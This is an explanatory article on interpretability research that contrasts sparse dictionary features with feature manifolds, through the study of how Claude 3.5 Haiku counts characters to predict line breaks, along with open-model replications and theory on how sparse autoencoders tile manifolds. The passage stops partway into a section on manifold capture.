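# Features and Manifolds in Interpretability: The Argument of Isaac Kauvar and Colleagues

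## Dictionary features, feature manifolds and the linebreaking study

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In October 2025, seven researchers at Anthropic published an explanation of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model released a year earlier, decides where to end a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen, Isaac Kauvar and four colleagues, among them Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, argued that two descriptions of the mechanism are both true. One lists many small units, called dictionary features, that switch on and off. The other follows a few smooth curves, called feature manifolds, through the model's internal state. The researchers found the mechanism using dictionary features, but they preferred the curves where they could get them because they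 thought the features made the explanation more complicated than it needed to be. An archival version with the same title followed in January 2026 (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026).

The argument belongs to all seven authors. Asterisks in the 2025 version mark Gurnee, Ameisen and Batson as core research contributors; Kauvar is listed third, without one. He had earlier worked in neuroscience at Stanford, where he built tools for recording activity across the whole cortex of a mouse. He also shared first authorship of a 2020 *Nature* paper there that linked dissociation, the detached state that ketamine can produce, to a rhythm in one cortical region.

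### Directions and dictionaries

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), each coded as an integer. At every token position it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while the other layers, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Later layers can use what earlier layers have worked out, such as that the text is in Arabic, only if it is stored in these vectors.

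For some years, researchers hoped that each concept had its own direction in the space of a model's activation vectors. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the model adds more of the pattern when the concept is more strongly present. The idea goes back to early word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* perpendicular directions but can have many more nearly perpendicular ones, so a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are present at once. This is known as superposition, and it would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, because each takes part in many unrelated concepts.

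A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained one on a transformer with a single layer. It decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary page, *Towards monosemanticity*. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write the quantity that training minimises, summed over many activation vectors $x$, as

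$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

The encoder $E$ has one row per dictionary feature. Multiplying $x$ by $E$ gives each feature a score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero to give the feature's activation. Each column of the decoder $D$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and output vectors. The second term counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. A bare count has no useful gradient for training, so in practice a smoother penalty replaces it. Without a penalty, the SAE could rebuild each vector from hundreds of features that mean nothing individually. Researchers decide what a dictionary feature stands for only after training, mostly by reading passages on which it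 is active.

A transcoder has the same design, but it reads the input to a layer and predicts what the layer computes from it. Its features therefore approximate a step of computation, rather than only describing a state as an SAE's features do. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, covers several layers with one dictionary. Each feature has a single activation and a separate decoder direction for each layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with ten million features. Features may be shared across layers less than the design suggests. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive a given feature's activation.

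A dictionary lists features, and an attribution graph adds the connections between them for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the output, and its edges show how features excited or inhibited one another. Researchers then prune whatever contributed little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features in place of the model's MLP neurons. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

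That last experiment was necessary because the graph describes the substitute network rather than the real model. Where the two disagree, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, which is a problem for linebreaking because it relies heavily on attention. Gurnee and colleagues added a method that traces attention back to pairs of features. Lindsey's team estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

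### Curves of directions

A feature manifold is a continuous curve or surface in activation space along which a model represents the values of one quantity, such as a date, a hue or a number of characters. Such a quantity takes one value from a range, and nearby values resemble each other, whereas a concept like "Texas" is roughly either present or absent.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature manifold precisely. They start with a set of values $Z$ and a distance between them, such as the years 1900 to 1999 and the number of years between any two. A continuous map $\phi$ gives each value $z$ a different direction, a vector $\phi(z)$ of length one, and the manifold is the set of all these directions. When the quantity is present in a text with value $z$ and strength $\rho$, the model adds $\rho\,\phi(z)$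 to its state. The older view, in which each concept has one direction, is the special case where $Z$ has a single member and only the strength can vary. The map also preserves how values connect, so an interval of values becomes a curve, a circle of values becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

A manifold's intrinsic dimension can be smaller than the dimension of the space it occupies. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to specify a point on the manifold. If the days of the week lie around a circle, an angle is enough, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But a circle needs a plane, so it occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. Models often use more dimensions than the minimum. Modell and colleagues found that the weekdays in Mistral 7B, an open model, form a loop that looks like a circle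 from above but weaves through a third dimension.

Modell and colleagues propose that a model represents a quantity $z$ along a curve that bends through extra dimensions because later layers can then compute more functions of $z$ in a single linear step. A layer's basic operation is to take weighted sums of coordinates. If the only useful coordinate is $z$ itself, these sums can only produce straight-line functions of $z$. With added coordinates for 1 and $z^2$, they can produce any quadratic, including one that peaks at $z = 0.4$ and falls on both sides. Making every polynomial up to degree $p$ available in this way takes $p + 2$ dimensions, one of which is used to keep the vector's length at one.

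The spacing of years along the curve can also differ from their spacing on the calendar. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but the more recent years are further apart. A logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, fits this spacing closely (a correlation of 0.99), though Modell and colleagues tried that scale only after a linear one had failed.

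### The weekday circle

The weekday circle came from Engels and colleagues, whose May 2024 paper challenged the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. They used a statistical test to distinguish a multidimensional feature from a combination of several ordinary ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with dog breeds. A circle cannot be split either way, because fixing its horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and both are active at most points.

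Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder directions of SAEs by similarity and scored the groups for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. They then intervened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" Moving the early-layer state to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire vector.

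Olah replied that July in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), writing that people had been using "linear representation" to mean both that features are one-dimensional and that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah argued that the second claim was the one that mattered and that a feature manifold can satisfy it. Every point on the manifold defines a ray from the origin. Moving outward along the ray strengthens the feature without changing its value, which depends on the ray's angle.

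But then each ray is an ordinary one-dimensional feature, and it is unclear why the rays should count as one multidimensional feature instead of a group of related ones. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the named days has a meaning, and a single feature is the more natural description. By that standard, seven directions in a ring with nothing meaningful between them are just a group. Olah offered this as some evidence, in an informal note, and expressed little confidence that the definitions would last.

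Modell and colleagues cite Lewis Smith among several researchers who argued in 2024 that one-direction features could not fully explain how models represent things. Finding thousands of interpretable directions shows that models represent many things as directions. It doesn't show that they represent everything that way, because an SAE will return a list of directions in either case.

The weekday circle has since done poorly on Olah's test. Engels and colleagues had found that Mistral 7B places "very early" on a given day slightly towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.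 Pushing the model's state halfway round the ring to the next day changed its predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally strong push off the ring, along the direction in which late and early prompts differ, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but not between the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete to begin with, and they did not test a continuous quantity.

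A circle in a model's activations is poor evidence that the model computes by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month falls six months after August. The months form a circle in the activations at the word "August", but the model adds ordinary numbers. It adds six and eight to get fourteen, and later layers convert fourteen to February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the model's state from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model printed the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never printed a month. Gurnee and colleagues make a claim that is harder to support, because they hold both that character counts lie on curves and that the model does its work by transforming those curves.

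### The task

Fixed-width text, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, is common in language models' training data. Each line ends at the last word boundary before some limit, and a model that predicts the next token has to predict these line breaks as well as the words. To study this in a controlled setting, Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks out of ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the correct line breaks with high probability by the third line.

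Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts that share a 50-character line limit. The last line of one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should break the line first. In the other prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so no break is needed. To get both right, the model must count the characters in the current line, know the line width, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with the length of the next word. That word is not yet in the text, and the model needs to know some chemistry to choose it.

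A person would see the right-hand margin, but the model has only a sequence of integers. A token's integer doesn't show how many letters the token contains, so the model has to learn each token's length during training. Some tokens are a single character and others a long word, so counting tokens gives only a rough guide, and the model has to add up their lengths from the last line break onwards.

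The width is harder still to work out, because the text never states it. Each earlier line only narrows it to a range, because the words on that line fitted and the next word did not. The first line of the aluminum prompt is 49 characters long, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so that line alone allows any limit from 49 to 52. Under a limit of 51 or 52, "aluminum" would have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues did not settle how Haiku combines the evidence from several lines. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

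## The same character count described as features and as a curve

At every token in a wrapped line, Haiku's residual stream holds an estimate of the line's character count so far, including the current token. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this estimate can be read equally well from which dictionary features are active, and how strongly, or from a position that moves along a curve as the line gets longer. They call this a duality and extend it to computation. When an attribution graph shows some features exciting others, the same step may also be a rotation of one curve onto another. The equivalence is limited because the features leave some reconstruction error, and researchers can trace a curve only for a quantity they already know how to measure.

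### Four descriptions of one count

Gurnee and colleagues found the features first. Two were active on the last word, "called", in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. One seemed to respond between 35 and 55 characters into a line, the other between 45 and 65. To find others like them, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation of every crosscoder feature over their wrapped prose at each character count. The averages for ten features varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each feature's activation rises and falls over one stretch of the line, and the stretches overlap, so the ten together cover the whole range. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely than either alone. The later stretches are wider, and crosscoders of other sizes produced features with similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features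 to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

The character count can also be described using a subspace, which requires no dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Individual tokens scatter around those averages because each token's state also holds other information about the text.

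Plotted in the six dimensions, the 150 averages form a curve ordered by character count. It looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt every token's state from the ten count features alone and averaged again. The rebuilt curve ran very close to the original, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. This close match is the most direct evidence for the duality between the features and the curve.

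The fourth description is a set of 150 probes, simple classifiers that each score the evidence for one count. Probes trained after layer 1 had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters, so the estimate at that stage is imprecise, which fits the width of the features' ranges. Six dimensions capture 82% of the variance among the probes' weights. The probes are mainly useful for studying what an attention head does to each count, which researchers can see by passing the probes through the head's weights.

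An even simpler probe might seem to make the curve unnecessary. After layer 1, a linear regression predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which means that a single weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count. But a regression only shows that the state advances steadily along some direction as the count grows. Consider a helix whose points are

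$$(\cos \omega c,\; \sin \omega c,\; c)$$

for each count $c$. The third coordinate is the count itself, so a regression would score perfectly, although the points do not lie on a straight line. The count would lie on a line only if nothing else about the state varied with it, and the PCA found several other dimensions that do.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 character counts. Evenly spaced points on a ray from the origin need either very long vectors at the far end or gaps so small that noise would blur them. Transformers also rescale vectors before a layer processes them, which removes most differences in length. Using 150 perpendicular directions would keep every count distinct but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between these options.

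Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape of the bends with a toy model in which the vector for each value should be similar to the vectors for nearby values and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions. When they compressed the vectors into five dimensions with as little distortion as possible, similarity no longer stayed at zero beyond nearby values, but became negative at moderate distances and positive again further out. They call this ringing, a signal-processing term for oscillation around a sharp peak, and it appears as ripples in the curve. The averages, the probes and the decoder directions of the count features all show it. In terms of features, ringing is interference between directions packed into too few dimensions.

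In a simulation, the researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into the same kind of rippled curve. The researchers describe this shape as optimal, but it is optimal for a pattern of similarity that they chose. The toy models make it plausible that crowding produced the ripples in Haiku, but they do not show that training optimized for that pattern of similarity.

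### Building the count

Attention heads do most of the counting. Their outputs affect the count representation four times as much as those of the MLPs, and counting starts in layer 0, the first layer. A head there uses the previous line break as a default target. One head attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and while it does, its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and favours a count of about 40, which it adjusts upwards if those tokens are long and downwards if short.

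Other heads make the switch at different distances from the line break. Each head's output lies almost along a ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The layer-1 heads refine the rough estimate from layer 0.

### How a boundary head compares count and width

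The model also needs the line width, and it stores the length of each completed line at the line break that ends it. These widths lie on their own curve, tiled by a separate family of features. Boundary heads align the two curves.

An attention head multiplies the state at the current token by one matrix, $W_Q$, to get a query, and the state at each earlier token by another, $W_K$, to get a key. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more the head draws on that earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for character count and line width, and compared the two sets before and after multiplying them by a boundary head's matrices. In the residual stream, the probe for each count was most similar to the probe for the equal width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After the multiplication it reached almost 1, and the probe for each count was most similar to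 the probe for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

A circle shows why this works. Suppose that count $i$ lies at angle $\theta i$ and width $w$ at angle $\theta w$, and that the head turns the counts forward by $\theta\varepsilon$. The score is then

$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\theta\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The head attends most strongly to the line break when the line width exceeds the character count by $\varepsilon$, which is when the current line is nearly full. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, a count of 45 matches a width of 50, and a count of 75 matches a width of 80. Because the offset is the same, one rotation works for every width.

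If both quantities lay on a straight line, the head could only stretch or shift them. Its score would be essentially the product of count and width, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most sharply bent curves would not work either, because no linear map slides them along themselves. A linear map can do this for a curve built from sines and cosines, and Haiku's curve is close to one. Sine and cosine components capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

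The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. Head 0, for example, gives about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku has boundary heads in several layers, usually in sets of about three, and each head in a set rotates the count curve by a different amount. In the set the researchers examined most closely, head 0's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, head 1's between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but the three add up to a curve in two dimensions on which the values are evenly spaced. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues used the geometry to predict that there would be others, because a single head cannot add the required curvature. The prediction was correct, which counts in favour of the geometric description.

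The same comparison can be written out in features. The state at the current token is roughly a sum of count-feature directions $d_a$ weighted by their activations $f_a$, and the state at the line break is a sum of width-feature directions $e_b$ weighted by activations $g_b$. Leaving out reconstruction error and everything unrelated to counting, the head's score is

$$\sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, T_{ab}, \qquad T_{ab} = (W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K e_b)$$

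$T$ is a table with a row for each count feature and a column for each width feature, and each entry gives how strongly that pair draws the head's attention to the line break. Every boundary head has its own table. On the prompt where the researchers first found the mechanism, the leading count feature stood for "35–50 characters so far" and the leading width feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. The rotation explains the pattern of the entries, which should be large where a width range sits slightly above a count range.

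### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate features that signal an approaching line end, whatever the next word is. The comparison with that word comes later. On the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature in the graph responds when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for "aluminum" as the upcoming word. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word just fits.

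For the geometric version, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states at about 90% of its depth, once for each number of characters remaining and once for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. When the model adds two perpendicular vectors, both can be recovered from their sum, so each combination of space remaining and token length has its own location. The combinations in which the token is too long fall on one side of a plane.

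On real text, that plane separated the places where a line break came next from those where it did not, with an AUC of 0.91. This means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the researchers labelled each case using the true next token, which Haiku can only predict. They also accept that a single plane cannot be the whole mechanism, because many words consist of several tokens. For the choice of "aluminum" itself, they had only the feature description.

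### What the interventions establish

A pattern in a model's activations may not affect its output, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the six-dimensional subspace. They first set the state's components in that subspace to zero at one early layer, with random subspaces of the same size as a comparison. Zeroing the components sharply worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

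The second intervention was more precise. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42, they subtracted the average state for that count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change at three adjacent early layers and set the preceding word, "also", to a count six lower so that the two tokens' counts were consistent. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Both kinds of intervention also worked on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining.

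These results establish that the subspace encodes the count and that Haiku uses it for line breaks. They are weaker evidence for the curve, because both descriptions predict them. Replacing the average for 42 moves the state to another point on the curve, but also turns some count features down and others up. Setting the subspace to zero removes the bends together with any straight-line component. A test of the curve would need to change its shape while keeping the counts distinct, or move the state off the curve and check whether the output changes as the geometry implies.

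Another experiment tested the counting heads by inserting the string "@@" into the aluminum prompt. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark the point from which to count, and some of the heads attend to it there. In the aluminum prompt, it drew those heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the few that lowered it substantially were mostly code symbols. The more a string drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break, the more it tended to lower that probability. This supports the account of what the heads attend to, but it isn't evidence about the shape of the curve.

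### The count in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so replications have used models with public weights. In January 2026, Viacheslav Sinii posted a draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, with plots for Llama 3.1 8B. It contains a sentence introducing a result contrary to Anthropic's, but the sentence breaks off into placeholder text before stating the result. A finished study from the technology company T-Tech followed in February. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) covers seven models and uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

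The main difference from Anthropic's result is where the count appears. In Haiku, a linear probe already did very well after layer 1, but in the open models the best layer was never one of the first two. The $R^2$ peaked at 0.791 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.868 in layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. The curve was also simpler. Three dimensions held 97.1% of the variance among Llama's averages, and the helix was usually clearest in the first three dimensions, with less consistent structure in the next three. GPT-2 did badly throughout, with a peak $R^2$ of 0.363. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, while Pythia-410m, a much smaller open model, predicted 63.8%, so Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more than size.

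They then searched published SAEs for Llama and Gemma for the features whose average activation varied most with position. Many responded to one stretch of the line, as in Haiku. When the researchers projected the average states onto the space spanned by these features' directions, the curve nearly overlapped the original. This test is easier than the one on Haiku because it uses only the features' directions and ignores how active they are. The study was entirely correlational, and because every line had the same width, it could not show how a model compares the count with different widths.

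The period of the fitted helix may reflect the range of counts that researchers averaged over, rather than a fixed cycle in the model. T-Tech's web version of the study reports that in Llama, Gemma and Qwen3-8B, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the length of the lines in the experiment. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the same period in Llama from counts of 1 to 150. When they extended the range to 300, the share of variance that an ideal helix captured fell from 0.69 to 0.18, because the curve did not make a second turn.

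Todd and colleagues also ran the missing causal test, measuring how many characters too early Llama broke its lines. Removing the top three PCA directions at layer 5 raised the average error at a line width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions made no difference. But removing a helix they had found with probes instead of PCA barely changed the error at widths up to 150.

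Todd and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to bring its layer-5 states closer to an ideal helix, without any training signal from the line breaks. Across widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. They regard this as support for the geometric account, but training the states towards evenly spaced points on a straight line did nearly as well, reducing the error to 8.4, and training a single direction to predict the count reduced it to 7.9. Most of the gain therefore came from representing the count more accurately, whatever the shape. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the model's state.

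The boundary-head mechanism has a close parallel in a larger model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a set number of words and found three heads in one layer whose outputs peak at successive stages of the sentence. They then gave the model random strings of equal length. In these heads, the keys at the end of an earlier string lie on a curve ordered by that string's length, the queries lie on a similar curve ordered by position in the current string, and the two match best where position equals length. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the new string would end at roughly the shorter length. This extends the mechanism to a model that others can examine, though it is not an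 independent replication, because two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study.

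## Why sparse dictionaries split a continuous quantity

The character count is a single number and its curve fits in six dimensions, yet Haiku's crosscoder represents it with ten features. Sparse dictionaries tend to tile a feature manifold, with each feature covering one stretch of it, because tiling lowers the sparsity penalty. It is less clear how far the tiling goes, but in theory a single common manifold could take up most of a dictionary.

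### The cost of a point on a circle

Suppose that a model represents some quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE has $n$ features whose directions are evenly spaced around it. A point that lies on one of these directions needs only that feature, with an activation of 1. The most expensive point is midway between two neighbours, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. Two equal activations of size $a$ add up to a vector of length $2a\cos(\pi/n)$, so rebuilding the point exactly costs a total activation of

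$$2a = \frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

This total comes to 1.41 with 4 features, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. The L1 penalty, a common substitute for counting the active features, grows with this total. All three dictionaries can rebuild the circle perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same, but the penalty is lower with 24 features than with 4. The benefit of adding features shrinks quickly. Averaged over the whole circle, the total is 27% above the minimum with 4 features, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24.

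A penalty on the number of active features also favours fine tiling. With 24 features, the nearest one alone can reconstruct any point with a squared error of at most 0.017, so activating a second would increase the penalty and barely reduce the error. With 4 features, the squared error from using only the nearest one can reach 0.5.

These figures assume an ideal encoder that always produces the activations with the lowest penalty. A real encoder, with its weighted sums and ReLU, gives each feature a rounded hump of activation on the circle. With more than four features, the exact solution with the lowest penalty requires a sharp peak instead. A trained SAE will therefore have either some reconstruction error or a higher penalty, so the calculation shows which solution the training objective favors, not the one a trained SAE reaches.

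In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs. The loss fell slightly with each increase and levelled off only after dozens of features.

### When one manifold absorbs a dictionary

Their paper appeared in September 2025, a month before the linebreaking study. It asks whether tiling common manifolds could leave too few features for rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat training as an allocation problem. Concept $i$, which may be a manifold or something simpler, occurs in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and an SAE that gives it $n_i$ features has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. The best dictionary of $N$ features minimises

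$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Real dictionaries break both assumptions.

If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and the SAE learns the $N$ most common concepts. On a manifold, extra features may keep reducing the loss. The model describes this with two exponents:

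$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly concept frequency falls with rank, and $\beta$ sets how quickly additional features reduce the loss on a manifold. When $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly, but each additional feature still reduces it a little.

At the best allocation, moving a feature from one concept to another brings no gain, so $n_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the most common manifolds take a fixed share of the features at any dictionary size, and the number of concepts grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

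A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold, every other concept was either present or absent, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts, and the remaining features, roughly 97 million, tiled the manifold.

The loss curve in the simulation is an assumption, so Michaud and colleagues also measured loss curves by training SAEs on synthetic manifolds. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, with $\beta$ at about 0.05 for six to eight dimensions. But when they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension. They consider this case more realistic because the distance corresponds to how strongly the quantity is present, which varies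 in real models.

The circle suggests why tiling is less likely when the radius varies. Four features that point left, right, up and down can rebuild a point at any radius, since doubling the radius doubles their activations. A feature that responds only to a narrow arc needs a threshold, and with a fixed threshold the width of the arc depends on the radius. For example, a feature that covers 30 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 is never active at radius 0.5 and covers 64 degrees on either side at radius 2.

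Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste features in this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of most manifolds. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In two SAEs, the features' frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also looked for the tightly clustered feature directions that very fine tiling would produce and found few. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features that pointed in almost exactly the same direction as a neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, all of those neighbours had stopped activating.

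In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction less in layers with more curved activations, and in the larger model curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers. But they measured the curvature of each layer's activations as a whole, which combine many manifolds, so the result cannot show whether any single manifold absorbs features.

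### The count at different dictionary sizes

Gurnee and colleagues addressed Michaud's concern for the one manifold they knew well, the count curve. If the curve absorbed features without limit, larger crosscoders should divide it into shorter stretches. But crosscoders of different sizes divided it into much the same ranges, with much the same gradual widening. Gurnee and colleagues call this tiling "in some sense canonical" and conclude that the curve does not seem to absorb features without limit.

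They hypothesize that the start of the line anchors the tiling, and a comparison with a circle makes this plausible. Rotating all the directions on a circle by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so the rotated tiling is as good as the original. But a character count has a fixed beginning, and a tiling that fits well there may no longer fit if every range shifts by five characters.

The features differed across dictionaries because some feature splitting occurred, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller dictionary. In the standard example, from Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all respond at about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another mainly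 on long lines, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full. The features therefore split by line width, without dividing the character count more finely.

The sparsity penalty can also produce this kind of split. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, but if there are nine, one for each combination, a blue square activates one feature instead of two, which the penalty favours. They found such combinations in practice by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. For example, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

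Leask and colleagues reserve the word "canonical" for a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The count features would fail that test, since a feature for 20 to 45 characters on long lines combines two quantities. Gurnee and colleagues make the narrower claim that dictionaries of different sizes divide this one curve at about the same places.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

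A dictionary doesn't have to tile a manifold. It could instead use a few features as coordinate axes, as the four features on the circle do. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested which of these happens in practice. Most of them work at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Michaud and colleagues also did their study. They say that an SAE captures a manifold spanning $k$ dimensions if one fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ features can rebuild every point $x$ on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

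$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $f_i(x)$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction. They distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch, and different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different features. In dilution, several features are active at every point, the active sets overlap heavily, and no group as small as $k$ is enough.

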